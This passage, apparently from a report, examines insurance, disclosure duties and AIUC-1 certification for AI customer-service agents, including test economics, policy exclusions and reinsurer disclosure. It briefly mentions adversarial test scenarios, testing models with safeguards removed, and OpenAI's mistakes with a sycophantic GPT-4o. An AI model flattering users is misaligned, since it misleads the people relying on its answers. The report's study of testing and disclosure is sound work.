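| Commissioner of tests | Applicant; claimants in a lawsuit | Contract; court order or subpoena | Claimants usually have to sue first |
| Holder of claims data | Policyholder, for its own claims; financial regulators | Contract or state law; regulators' statutory powers | Other policyholders' claims are confidential |
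| Sponsor of a certificate | The certified firm | Certification contract | Customers must ask the certified firm |
| Buyer of reinsurance | Reinsurer | Fair presentation in the UK; good faith in the United States | Mostly applies before the contract |

An injured person can sometimes see the insurance policy but not the insurer's tests. Early in a lawsuit in American federal court, the defendant must hand over any policy that might pay the claim. In England, claimants can generally get information about the policy only if the defendant is insolvent. The Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010 then lets them ask who the insurer is and what the policy covers.

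### The insurer's duty of good faith

In Carter v Boehm, Lord Mansfield said that good faith binds both sides. He gave the example of an underwriter who insures a ship's voyage while privately knowing that the ship has already arrived. The underwriter would have to return the premium.

Banque Financière v Westgate (1990) shows how little this duty may be worth. Several banks had made loans secured by gemstones and by insurance against the borrower's failure to repay. An employee of the insurance broker told the banks that all the cover was in place when part of it was not. An underwriter at the leading insurer found out and said nothing, and the banks lent more. The borrower turned out to be a fraudster, the gemstones were worth very little, and the policies excluded losses from fraud.

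The Court of Appeal held that the insurer should have told the banks about the broker's employee. It said an insurer must disclose facts it knows that are material to the risk or to whether a claim would succeed, if a prudent policyholder would consider them when choosing that insurer. But the only remedy was to cancel the policy and recover the premium, which was useless to banks that had lost their loans. The House of Lords also rejected the banks' claim for damages, partly because the fraud exclusion would have defeated their insurance claims even if all the cover had been in place.

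The Insurance Act 2015 appears to have removed even that remedy, because it abolished cancellation for policyholders as well as insurers and did not give policyholders damages instead. They can still sue if the insurer made a false statement or took unreasonably long to pay a valid claim. American policyholders are better protected once they have a claim, because courts in many states award damages, sometimes punitive ones, against insurers that unreasonably refuse to pay. Those cases rarely concern what insurers disclose before selling a policy.

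### When the insurer's own test finds a danger

Suppose the supplier applies for cover, and the insurer asks the supplier's AI agent 500 questions about medicines and gets 15 dangerous answers. The supplier knows nothing about this.

If the insurer refuses cover, it generally does not have to explain why, unless it promised to share the results. If it offers cover, the supplier could argue under Westgate that the fault is material to the risk, but this argument is awkward because a supplier that knew about the fault would want insurance even more. The argument is stronger if the policy excludes medical advice, since the fault then affects whether the supplier could recover anything. In both cases the supplier would struggle to find a useful remedy.

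An insurer that knows of a fault in a supplier's system still has a selfish reason to tell the supplier. A business need not disclose what its insurer already knows, so an insurer that stays silent and takes the premium could not later reduce a claim because the supplier had failed to mention that fault. The insurer would do better to require a repair. Once the supplier has the test results, it also has to consider its own duties to warn deployers and inform other insurers.

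Requiring an insurer to tell the supplier's customers about its test results is harder. English and American law generally do not require people to warn strangers about dangers they did not create. In Tarasoff v Regents (1976), the California Supreme Court made an exception for therapists whose patients threaten others, but it relied on the special relationship between therapist and patient. An insurer that has only tested an agent has no obvious relationship of that kind with a pharmacy's customers. It will often also have promised to keep the results confidential.

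A promise of confidentiality does not always prevent an insurer from giving a warning. In W v Egdell (1990), a psychiatrist examined a detained patient for the patient's own solicitors and thought he was still dangerous. When the solicitors did not use the report, the psychiatrist sent it to the hospital. The Court of Appeal held that the public interest justified this. On the same reasoning, an English insurer could probably tell an appropriate authority about an AI system's potentially fatal answers if the supplier refused to act. The case permits disclosure but does not require it. An insurer that published its raw results could also face a claim if its grader was wrong.

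The insurer has no clear duty to share test results with the applicant, its customers or the public. An applicant can address the most important cases by having the insurer agree, before testing starts, to share any result that suggests a danger to health, whether or not it offers cover.

### Liability for a careless inspection

An insurer can take on a duty to other people by offering safety services. Section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which many American courts follow, applies when someone undertakes a service for another person and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect third parties. If that person is careless and a third party suffers physical harm, the third party can sue in any of three situations:

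- The carelessness increased the risk.
- The person had taken over a duty that the client owed to the third party.
- The client or the third party relied on the service.

In Nelson v Union Wire Rope (1964), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against an insurer that had advertised its safety engineering and had carelessly inspected a building site where a hoist later fell. Several states, including Illinois, later passed statutes protecting workplace insurers from such claims. Courts also tend to reject claims when an insurer inspected only for its own purposes, as New York's highest court did in Jansen v Fidelity & Casualty (1992).

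An insurer that tests an agent once to set a premium faces little risk of liability under section 324A. The risk is greater for an insurer that sells quarterly testing as a safety service, especially if the supplier stops running its own tests as a result. A customer who took a wrong dose could then argue that the supplier had relied on the insurer. Someone who missed a refund deadline could not bring a claim under section 324A, because it covers only physical harm.

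Trout and colleagues want insurers to require regular evaluations and help policyholders repair faults. But the more an insurer helps, the easier it is to argue that it undertook to protect people, which gives insurers a reason to help less. The statutes that shield workplace insurers address this problem, but they may not cover software tests.

### What AIUC-1 tests

Some firms certify AI agents for customers and insurers to rely on. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, publishes a standard called AIUC-1. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) describes it as the only published standard written specifically for AI agents that combines certification with simulated attacks. (Mindgard sells security testing, so it gains from interest in the standard.)

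According to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), auditors accredited by AIUC check the supplier's safeguards and AIUC runs technical tests. AIUC then reviews the evidence and issues the certificate. The standard calls for outside tests at least every three months. They cover harmful answers, answers outside the agent's intended scope, invented facts, unsafe use of tools and any other risks the supplier has identified.

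These tests could have helped the hypothetical supplier. The standard gives healthcare advice as an example of an out-of-scope answer, so tests of a shopping agent would probably include questions about medicines, which the supplier's own 3,000 conversations left out.

The tests are mainly attempts to make the agent fail, so passing them doesn't put an upper limit on how often it fails in ordinary use. Mindgard reports a library of more than 5,000 scenarios, many of them variations on the same attacks. An agent could resist them all and still give 0.4% of ordinary customers a harmful answer.

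If the agent began failing the day after a quarterly test, it could give 24,000 harmful answers before the next test, about 1,200 of them on medicines. The standard requires suppliers to test significant changes themselves before release, but this helps only if the supplier knows about the change and its tests are good.

### What a reader of the certificate can see

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because an AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months and reflects only the annual audit. Zeltser also points out that the supplier decides which agent to certify and with which tools and data. A supplier might certify its shopping agent but sell a pharmacy a version connected to prescription records.

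The standard requires limits on publishing technical information that could help attackers, and its guidance includes performance metrics in that category. Some details can help attackers, but a failure rate on refund questions would help customers far more than criminals. A supplier could follow this guidance and still give customers the figures privately.

It is also unclear what happens after a failed quarterly test. Mindgard found no published procedure for repairs or a grace period. A customer that relies on the certificate should therefore require the supplier to report any failed test or suspension.

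Among comparable certificates, ISO 42001 covers how a company manages AI, and SOC 2 is an auditor's report on its general controls, such as data security. Zeltser notes that neither focuses on the agent's behaviour. A company with excellent procedures can therefore still have an unreliable chatbot.

AIUC cautions that certification shows conformity with stated criteria and does not guarantee safety. It also says that a provider's certificate does not prove that a particular customer has configured the system properly. Suppliers should repeat these limits when they advertise the certificate, because "AIUC-1 certified" can mislead in the same ways as "passed safety testing".

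### One company, several roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificate and arranges insurance for certified agents. According to the auditing firm Schellman, AIUC's team also helps suppliers fix gaps before testing them. AIUC may therefore end up testing fixes it advised on.

Zeltser compares AIUC with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were often too generous. AIUC could similarly attract more suppliers, and sell more insurance, by making its certificate easier to obtain. There is no public evidence that it has done so.

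AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt their own insurance business. In Fortune (2025), co-founder Rune Kvist argued that insurance creates a financial incentive to reduce risk. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* similarly argues for compulsory liability insurance, under which insurers would risk their own capital on their assessments, a pressure that is absent when developers choose their own auditors.

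How far this answers the objection depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It designs and prices policies for a licensed insurer, which pays the claims, while AIUC earns commission and possibly a bonus if claims are low. Suppose an intermediary earns 20% of a £120,000 premium, plus 5% if there are no large claims. A £5 million claim would cost it a £6,000 bonus, while the insurer would lose millions. The intermediary would still have reason to be careful, because a large claim could hurt its reputation and an insurer that kept losing money would eventually stop working with it, but these incentives are slower and weaker than having to pay the claim.

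AIUC's other safeguards are that it publishes the standard, uses outside auditors and discloses its commercial interest. According to the auditing firm Sensiba, more than 250 security leaders back the standard, and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, helped to develop it. The outside auditors provide a useful check on documents and logs, but the supplier chooses its auditor from those AIUC approves. One of these auditors, BSI, describes its part as an audit of governance, policies and operational controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests that matter most here.

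As a further safeguard, AIUC could let an independent laboratory repeat a sample of its tests and publish how many applicants fail. Until then, an insurer that reads an AIUC-1 report should treat it as useful evidence and ask for the underlying results. Trout and colleagues cite Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to address electrical hazards, as a precedent for standards backed by insurance. The precedent is good for insurers that pay claims themselves but weaker for a company that mainly earns commission.

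### Whether an injured person can sue a certifier

In Hempstead v General Fire Extinguisher (1967), a man injured by an exploding fire extinguisher sued Underwriters Laboratories for approving the extinguisher's design. A federal court in Delaware applied section 324A and let the claim continue.

The EU's Court of Justice considered a certifier's duties in Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland (C-219/15) in 2017. Elisabeth Schmitt had received breast implants made by the French manufacturer PIP, which had secretly used industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, which had certified PIP's quality system under EU law, announced its visits in advance and did not examine the implants or check the business records that might have exposed the fraud.

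The court held that the certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or read the records. But if the certifier had evidence that a product might break the rules, it had to take all the steps needed to meet its obligations. The court left the question of whether patients could claim damages to national law. Schmitt lost in Germany, but the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a separate case in 2021.

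Schmitt does not directly govern AIUC-1, because TÜV Rheinland was performing a role created by EU law and AIUC-1 is voluntary. The ruling's treatment of warning signs could still influence a court. A certifier that tests every quarter might not have to look for faults between tests, but one that received reports of wrong doses and did nothing would be hard to defend. AIUC may be more exposed on this point than an ordinary certifier, because it could learn through its insurance work of claims against agents it has certified.

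English courts distinguish injuries from other losses. In The Nicholas H (1995), a ship sank after a surveyor had let it sail with temporary repairs, and the House of Lords held that the surveyor's organisation owed no duty of care to the owners of the cargo. In Perrett v Collins (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a light aircraft did owe a duty of care to an injured passenger. A customer harmed by advice on medicines would therefore have a better claim against a certifier than a retailer that lost sales would.

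### Cover that disappears at renewal

Insurers are also changing what they cover. In 2026, Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The National Law Review describes their scope.

| Form | What it excludes when it arises from generative AI | Example from the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | A pharmacy loses general liability cover for both wrong doses and defamatory answers |
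| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | The pharmacy loses cover for defamatory answers but keeps it for wrong doses |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under products and completed operations cover | The supplier loses this cover for injuries caused by its agent |

None of these forms has much effect on a claim over a wrong refund deadline, because general liability insurance does not usually cover purely financial losses. Professional or technology liability insurance might cover them, but Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) describes an "absolute" AI exclusion that the insurer Berkley has introduced for that kind of policy and for directors' liability. The exclusion defines AI to include almost any software that infers how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions.

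The words "arising out of" can also be read broadly. According to another National Law Review article, the exclusion may apply even if AI is not the only cause of a loss. If a pharmacist reads out a dose that the agent drafted, the insurer could argue that the exclusion applies. The pharmacy would reply that a human professional gave the advice and that, as Jones Day point out, courts read exclusions narrowly. Courts have not yet tested the new forms.

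Insurers are adopting AI exclusions unevenly. Hindustan Times reports that AIG and Chubb are among the insurers that can use Verisk's exclusions, and that Verisk is considering more for AI agents. The broker Marsh told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to seek cover elsewhere.

An attached form can remove the cover that mattered most from a renewal that otherwise looks unchanged. New York requires insurers to give most commercial policyholders at least 60 days' notice if the insurer will renew only with reduced cover or a new exclusion. If the notice is late, the old terms generally continue for a time. In many other states, courts hold an insurer to the earlier cover if it did not clearly point out the reduction.

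Under English law, business policyholders have less protection and are largely responsible for reading the renewed contract. Courts may refuse to enforce an unusually harsh term that nobody pointed out to the policyholder, but AI exclusions may soon be too common to count as unusual. Financial Conduct Authority rules require insurers to give customers appropriate information in good time, but the rules apply less fully to large commercial risks, and a business generally cannot sue for a breach. An insurer that adds an exclusion while saying it is renewing "on the same terms" makes a false statement, which gives the policyholder a much better claim.

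A pharmacy can learn very little from a form number alone. A useful notice would read, "Your current policy may cover injuries caused by your chatbot's answers, but from 1 January you will not be covered for them." It should arrive early enough for the pharmacy to buy other cover and to report any known failures under the current policy before it ends.

### What an insurer must tell its reinsurer

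An insurer that buys reinsurance, known as a ceding insurer, must itself disclose to the reinsurer. The Insurance Act 2015 applies to reinsurance, so the insurer must search its own files and make a fair presentation of the risks it wants to pass on.

Dependence on a single model can be material even if it does not change the average loss. Suppose an insurer covers 600 businesses whose agents run on the same model, and each has a 1% chance a year of a failure that costs the insurer £50,000. If the failures are independent, the insurer expects six claims a year, costing £300,000. If a defect in the model causes all of them, the average cost is still £300,000 a year, but the insurer has no claims in most years and 600 claims, costing £30 million, in about one year in a hundred.

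If the reinsurer pays only the part of a year's losses above £10 million, it will almost never pay for independent failures. But it can expect to pay £20 million once in a hundred years for a shared defect, which averages £200,000 a year. The reinsurer would miss nearly all of this risk if its list of policyholders left out which models they use.

An insurer should disclose to its reinsurer how many policyholders use AI agents, which models they depend on, which policies do not mention AI, and what serious failures it knows about, including those from its own tests. If it withholds this information, the reinsurer may be able to reduce its payment, but the insurer still owes its policyholders in full.

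An insurer with silent cover may not have this information because it never asked policyholders for it. It would probably have to search its application forms and claims files, but courts have not decided whether it must also write to thousands of policyholders. It can at least tell the reinsurer that it has never asked about AI, which would prompt a careful reinsurer to investigate.

General reassurance about AI risk is a poor substitute for specific disclosure. Trout and colleagues cite one survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap between their results is only suggestive. But an underwriter who has never asked policyholders about their AI agents has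 little basis for telling a reinsurer that the risk is under control.

American disclosure law is stricter for reinsurance than for ordinary business insurance, and an insurer generally has to volunteer material facts to its reinsurer. In the Union Indemnity case (1996), New York's highest court let reinsurers cancel their contracts because the insurer had not disclosed that it was insolvent. An American insurer that learned of a dangerous AI agent could therefore have to tell its reinsurer, even if the supplier had no duty to tell the insurer.

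## Whether a duty to disclose discourages testing

Most disclosure duties cover only information that a company has or ought to have. A supplier that never tests its agent has no failed test to report to its insurer, and no customer can accuse it of hiding one. Economists have argued for decades about the effects of such duties. Some think sellers of good products will publish their results anyway, so a duty adds little. Others think a duty gives companies a reason not to look for faults. Much depends on whether buyers can tell that a seller is withholding results.

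### Why silence might give a supplier away

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) argues that rational buyers will assume the worst about a seller who stays silent. In one example, a seller offers a box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller is not allowed to lie but does not have to give the exact number. If the seller labels the box "at least six", buyers conclude it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. If the seller gives no number, they conclude the box is empty. The seller gains nothing by being vague and so reveals the true number.

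Economists use the term unravelling for a process in which each disclosure pushes the next supplier to disclose. Suppose five suppliers test their agents and find rates of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 harmful answers per 10,000 conversations. If all five stay silent, customers assume the average, which is 30. The suppliers with rates of 10 and 20 therefore publish their results. The average among the silent suppliers is now 40, so the one with a rate of 30 publishes too. The average then rises to 45, so the supplier with a rate of 40 publishes, and customers know that the only silent supplier is the worst.

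Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who may conceal any data about a product but may not misreport it. If communication is free and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer treats every omission as very bad news, so the salesman does best by revealing everything.

On this view, a law against lying would be enough to protect customers, without a separate duty to disclose. The argument depends on five premises, and none of them fully holds for tests of AI agents.

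| Premise | Does it hold for tests of an AI agent? |
|---|---|
| The seller knows the product's quality | Only if it has run a good test |
| Buyers know that the seller knows | Usually not, because an untested agent looks the same as one whose failures the supplier has hidden |
| Buyers can check the seller's claims cheaply | Seldom, because the supplier holds the logs, although the law punishes false claims |
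| Revealing the result costs nothing | Partly; a failure rate is cheap to publish, but transcripts may contain private data |
| Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence | Not if they have never thought about AI, like many insurers with silent cover |

The second premise is the most problematic. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows that unravelling can stop early if some firms have not tested and customers cannot tell which ones.

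Suppose there are 100 suppliers and half have tested their agents. The tested suppliers are split evenly among the five failure rates above, with ten at each rate. The untested suppliers have the same mix of rates, so they average 30, but none of them knows its own rate. The tested suppliers with rates of 10, 20 and 30 publish. That leaves 50 untested suppliers and 20 tested ones with rates of 40 or 50, and the average for these 70 is about 34. A supplier with a rate of 40 would look worse if it published, so it does not. Customers now think the 20 worst tested agents are safer than they are, and that the untested agents are slightly more dangerous on average than they are.

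Suppliers that have not tested their systems would like to prove that they have nothing to hide. Polinsky and Shavell assume that they cannot, because an auditor cannot reliably certify that a firm does not know something. This seems realistic for AI, because an auditor can confirm from records that a test took place, but cannot tell from missing records whether the supplier ran no test or deleted the results.

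Grossman also considers products whose quality is hard to describe but whose breakdowns are easy to see. In that case a full warranty can replace disclosure, and buyers become suspicious of any seller who offers less. An AI supplier could promise to compensate anyone who loses money or is hurt because of an answer. This would help customers who could not make sense of a test log. But people may never notice that an answer was wrong, deployers can cause failures by switching off filters, and a small supplier may be unable to pay 8,000 claims.

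### Adverse selection in insurance

Insurers have a related problem called adverse selection. Businesses that know they are likely to claim have the most reason to buy cover, and this can drive safer customers out of the market. Milgrom summarises earlier economic models in which the people most likely to suffer a loss buy the most comprehensive insurance.

Suppose half of AI suppliers cost their insurer an average of £20,000 a year in claims and the other half cost £100,000. An insurer that cannot tell them apart must charge at least £60,000 to cover its claims. If the safer suppliers know they are safe and will pay no more than £40,000, they leave. The remaining customers cost an average of £100,000 each, so the insurer has to raise its price to at least that amount.

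The duty of fair presentation counteracts this by making the riskier suppliers reveal their failed tests. If no supplier had tested its agent, though, none would know which group it belonged to, so each would expect to cost £60,000 and many would pay that for cover. Secret testing can therefore damage an insurance market that worked tolerably well when no supplier knew its own risk, even though the tests themselves are useful.

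An insurer can respond by testing applicants itself or by refusing to cover AI. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, insurers are interested in exclusions because they believe AI risks are too broad, diverse and obscure to price correctly. Better disclosure of test results would address only the obscurity.

### The case that a duty reduces testing

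In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm can pay to find out how dangerous its product is. Customers know the range of possible dangers but not whether the firm has tested the product. A test is always worth more to the firm if it may keep the result secret. It can then hide a bad result, and by publishing a good enough one it escapes some of the suspicion that falls on silent firms. More firms therefore test when disclosure is voluntary.

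Polinsky and Shavell prove that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for the public, and they could not find a simple condition that determines which. Compulsory disclosure lets customers avoid products that have failed, and it removes the unfair suspicion of firms that have never tested. Voluntary disclosure leads firms to test more, so customers hear about more safe products that they would otherwise have avoided.

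Extra testing can be worth encouraging because a firm usually receives only part of the benefit. Suppose demand is linear and disclosure is compulsory. Let a be the most any customer would pay minus the production cost per unit, b the slope of the demand curve, and h the expected harm per unit. The firm's profit is (a − h)²/4b, while the greatest possible benefit to society is (a − h)²/2b. The firm's share is always half, so if a test costs £60,000 and is worth £100,000 to society, the firm will not run it because it would receive only £50,000 of the benefit.

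Earlier work was more favorable to mandatory disclosure. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that requiring sellers to disclose is socially desirable, and that only buyers may need to be allowed to stay silent. A mining company, for example, might not survey land before making an offer if it had to tell the owner what it found. A later article, *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, argues that the conclusion about sellers holds only if both sides start with the same information. AI suppliers normally know more than their customers even before a formal test, because they built the agent. Shavell's result therefore gives only limited support for requiring them to disclose.

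Polinsky and Shavell find that the two disclosure rules have the same effect if a firm must fully compensate everyone its product harms, whether or not it was careless. Customers then no longer care how risky the product is, so a bad result does not reduce sales. The European Union's Product Liability Directive imposes this kind of liability for injuries. In Europe, a duty to disclose should therefore discourage tests on medicines less than tests on refunds, although money cannot fully compensate someone for a serious injury.

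Full liability can even give a firm a reason to publish bad results, because the firm saves money if customers can use them to protect themselves. For example, a supplier that must pay for every wrong dose would want pharmacies to know that they should stop the system from answering questions about medicines.

### What a test is worth to a supplier

Suppose a test costs a supplier £50,000. Compared with not testing, a pass brings in £100,000 of extra profit, a disclosed failure loses £400,000, and a hidden failure loses nothing beyond the cost of the test. The supplier thinks it has an 80% chance of passing.

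If the supplier may hide a failure, the expected value of testing is:

0.8 × £100,000 + 0.2 × £0 − £50,000 = +£30,000

If it must disclose a failure, the expected value is:

0.8 × £100,000 − 0.2 × £400,000 − £50,000 = −£50,000

The supplier would run the test under the first rule but not the second. The table shows how other changes affect its decision when disclosure is compulsory.

| Situation | Value of testing | Value of not testing | Does the supplier test? |
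|---|---|---|---|
| Failures may be hidden | +£30,000 | £0 | Yes |
| Failures must be disclosed | −£50,000 | £0 | No |
| The same, but being untested costs £100,000 | −£50,000 | −£100,000 | Yes |
| The same as the second row, but repairing a fault saves £300,000 | +£10,000 | £0 | Yes |
| The same as the second row, but a repair and clean retest cut the loss from a failure to £100,000 | +£10,000 | £0 | Yes |

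If suppliers may hide failures, all those with more than a 50% chance of passing will test, but if they must disclose them, only those with more than a 90% chance will. The duty therefore deters suppliers with a real chance of failing, whose agents most need a test, and doesn't affect the most confident ones.

Customers have reason to be wary of an untested agent because, as Polinsky and Shavell note, when firms have some idea of their own risk, a decision not to test suggests that the risk is above average. If that suspicion costs an untested supplier £100,000 in lost business, every supplier with more than a 70% chance of passing will test. At £200,000, the duty to disclose no longer deters anyone who would have tested under the more lenient rule. Customers can create this cost by refusing to buy untested agents, and insurers can do so by charging more to cover them.

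The strongest reason to expect suppliers to keep testing is probably that they can repair the faults they find. Polinsky and Shavell leave this out because firms in their model choose how carefully to make the product before they learn how dangerous it is. A software supplier can change its agent after a bad result. In the fourth row of the table, finding a fault before release saves £300,000 in refunds, claims and lost customers, after deducting the cost of repair. The supplier has a 20% chance of finding one, so this adds £60,000 to the value of the test. The last row assumes that customers forgive most of a failure once the supplier has repaired it and shown them a clean retest.

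A supplier that dislikes the duty could also run an easier test. An agent that gives one harmful answer in 1,000 conversations is unlikely to get through 3,000 without one, but it has a 74% chance of getting through 300. Regulators could specify the test, but Polinsky and Shavell doubt that regulators know enough to do this well. Their example is American mattress makers, who must test their products against a flame for 30 minutes but do not have to test whether the smoke is toxic. A rule that required only "a safety test" for customer-service agents could likewise leave questions about medicines untested.

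The disincentive continues after release, because a supplier that must warn people about known dangers may prefer not to check its production conversations for failures. The law limits this by also holding suppliers responsible for dangers they should have known about, so a supplier that avoids checking can still be liable.

### What happened in cybersecurity

The theory predicts that companies will avoid creating information that could hurt them. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) looked for this behavior among companies that had suffered cyberattacks. They conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, insurers, regulators and the forensic investigators who work out how attackers got in.

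None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. They feared that people suing the company would obtain it. Many blamed recent court decisions that refused to treat such reports as privileged, including the Capital One ruling of 2020. One lawyer said about three-quarters of investigations produced a written report before that ruling, and at most a quarter did afterwards.

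Several lawyers were least likely to want a report when the company's security had been very poor. The existing reports therefore gave too favourable a picture of companies' security, just as published test results would of AI systems' safety if suppliers could hide failures. When lawyers allowed a report, they often edited it. One told investigators to use no adjectives or adverbs. Others kept out recommendations, because a company that adopted three out of nine might have to explain the other six in court after another attack. Investigators said this left IT staff with nothing in writing to show managers when asking for money.

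Security assessments before an attack are a closer comparison with testing an AI agent before release, but here the interviews give less support to the theory. Most interviewees doubted that companies would skip assessments for fear of lawsuits, because finding weaknesses was worth the risk. Some lawyers disagreed. Lawyers also softened the results, for example by removing alarming language, and one had asked for a particularly bad assessment to stay in draft. This suggests that companies kept testing but wrote down less of what they found.

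The researchers acknowledge that interviews cannot show how common a practice is or prove what causes it. They found some participants through other participants' recommendations, did not interview companies' own general counsel, and took notes because recording made people uncomfortable. They sent their findings to everyone they had interviewed, and the replies led to only minor changes. Another weakness is that security lawyers and investigators would seldom meet a company that had avoided assessments altogether.

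The findings apply to AI only by analogy. Fear of lawsuits also differs from a duty to disclose, which could require a company to record information its lawyers would prefer not to put in writing. AI suppliers do have a similar incentive, because claimants could use their test records against them. But some AI companies have published unflattering results. OpenAI, for example, disclosed the weaker results of its simulation method and its mistakes with the sycophantic GPT-4o. Because it chose to publish both, they are little evidence of what it or other companies keep private.

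None of this measures whether a duty to disclose changes how much AI companies test. California's SB 53 might eventually provide some evidence, but it covers only a few companies, and their testing methods change so quickly that a before-and-after comparison would be hard to interpret.

### Whether insurers reduce harm

An insurer can charge more to cover untested systems, which would offset the discouraging effect of a duty to disclose. But insurance can also make a business less careful because somebody else pays for its mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. There is a long dispute about "regulation by insurance" and whether insurers prevent more harm than they encourage.

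Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes a way to judge case by case whether insurance reduces harm. It first considers how careful firms would be without insurance. They may already take too little care because they are overconfident, are racing competitors, expect the government to rescue them or could not pay for all the damage they cause. A firm with £1 million in assets can lose no more than £1 million, even if it causes £50 million of harm. Insurance then adds moral hazard. Insurers can counter this by making policyholders pay the first part of each loss, charging more for riskier practices, monitoring policyholders and refusing cover to those who ignore safety standards. Insurance reduces harm only if these measures outweigh the moral hazard.

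How hard insurers try to prevent accidents depends on the kind of policyholder, risk and insurer, and on the structure of the market. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that market forces do little to prevent, and much less with small risks and accidents involving a firm's own products, where the threat of losing customers already encourages care. Most of the harmful answers in the invented case fall into the second group, so on Trout's analysis insurance would do comparatively little to prevent them.

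Trout recommends legally requiring the largest AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised insurer that they own together. The requirement would bar a developer from setting up its own insurer to cover only itself. Trout works for AIUC, which could benefit from compulsory insurance, although the company did not fund the article.

The Institute for Law & AI gives a reason why one large insurer might do better than many small ones. Making a house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours. The owner isn't rewarded for that protection, but an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood is, because it pays fewer claims. Suppose 600 businesses use agents built on the same model, and a £500,000 testing programme would save an average of £2,000 in claims per business. No single business would pay for it. An insurer covering all 600 would save £1.2 million,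 so it should fund the programme. If four insurers shared the market equally, each would save only £300,000, so the programme would happen only if they agreed to split the cost.

Insurers have helped improve safety in other fields. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* cites the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers set up in 1959. The institute developed crash ratings and lobbied for airbags, and the article credits it with contributing to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. Better roads, medicine and government rules also helped, so the insurers' contribution is hard to isolate. Trout and colleagues point to the Closed Claims Project, which used pooled medical malpractice claims to develop safer practices. In both cases, insurers or researchers could see what had caused the losses.

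AI is already leading to legal claims large enough to interest insurers. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) describes Wolf River Electric, a solar-panel installer that says it lost $24 million in sales because of false AI-generated search results and sued Google for $110 million. An insurer that had to pay a claim of that size would have a strong reason to ask how Google tests its search summaries.

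The sceptics doubt that insurers act on such reasons often enough. Trout summarises the objections of Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two law professors who studied the limits of regulation by insurance. They found insurers that failed to control moral hazard, failed to cooperate and underpriced policies to win business. Some encouraged policyholders to tick boxes or hide information instead of becoming safer. In Lawfare, Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff extend the argument to AI. They expect companies that face new liability for AI to buy insurance against it, as retailers did when laws began to require them to report data breaches. If AI insurance then develops as cyber insurance did, they argue, liability will improve safety only to a limited extent.

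The cybersecurity interviews partly support this objection, because insurers helped to create the practices that limited what they could learn about attacks. Many cyber policies include an emergency number that connects the policyholder directly to a law firm. Lawyers who got much of their work from insurers were particularly likely to tell investigators not to write a report, and lawyers often refused to give insurers any written account of an attack. Insurers therefore found it harder to learn which security measures worked.

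Trout and colleagues want AI insurers to encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. The insurer would learn why the agent had failed and could use that when it next set premiums. But the supplier's lawyers would reasonably worry that an injured customer could obtain the same report.

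## What a disclosure rule would have to specify

The effect of a disclosure rule depends on its details. For example, lawyers would have less reason to fear a forensic report that only the insurer may read than one that an injured customer can obtain. The rule's drafters have to decide what suppliers must disclose, what triggers a further disclosure, how fast it must follow, who receives it, who checks it, and how far the law protects those who report.

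### Test conditions and the version tested

A useful disclosure starts with the version tested and the test conditions. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, a 2026 paper on testing AI agents, argues that prompt formats, settings and the software around a model are part of what a test measures. It also warns that an agent that fails intermittently may be unacceptable even with a good average score.

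The disclosure should give the number of times the supplier asked each question. If an agent gets a question wrong one time in ten, asking it once will miss the fault 90% of the time. Asking it ten times gives a 65% chance of finding the fault.

Suppliers may object that test records contain trade secrets. This is a fair concern about the agent's system prompt or the design of its filters, but a weak reason to withhold the number of test conversations or the subjects the tests left out, because a competitor could not copy the agent from either. Charnock and colleagues address the same objection for models that developers use internally. They suggest publishing summaries, sharing sensitive details only with regulators and trusted outside reviewers, and delaying publication of some commercially sensitive facts.

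### Results with and without safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and two colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, propose in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) that developers test each model twice, once with its safeguards and once without. The test without safeguards estimates what an attacker could do after getting past them. The test with safeguards measures how well they work, although it can understate the danger because people keep finding new ways round them.

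The proposal concerns dangers such as chemical weapons, but it also suits a customer-service agent. Suppose the supplier asks its agent 300 questions about medicines, and the agent gives 9 dangerous answers without a filter and none with it. A pharmacy that sees only the second result might switch off the filter to speed up replies, without realising that about 3% of answers about medicines could then be dangerous.

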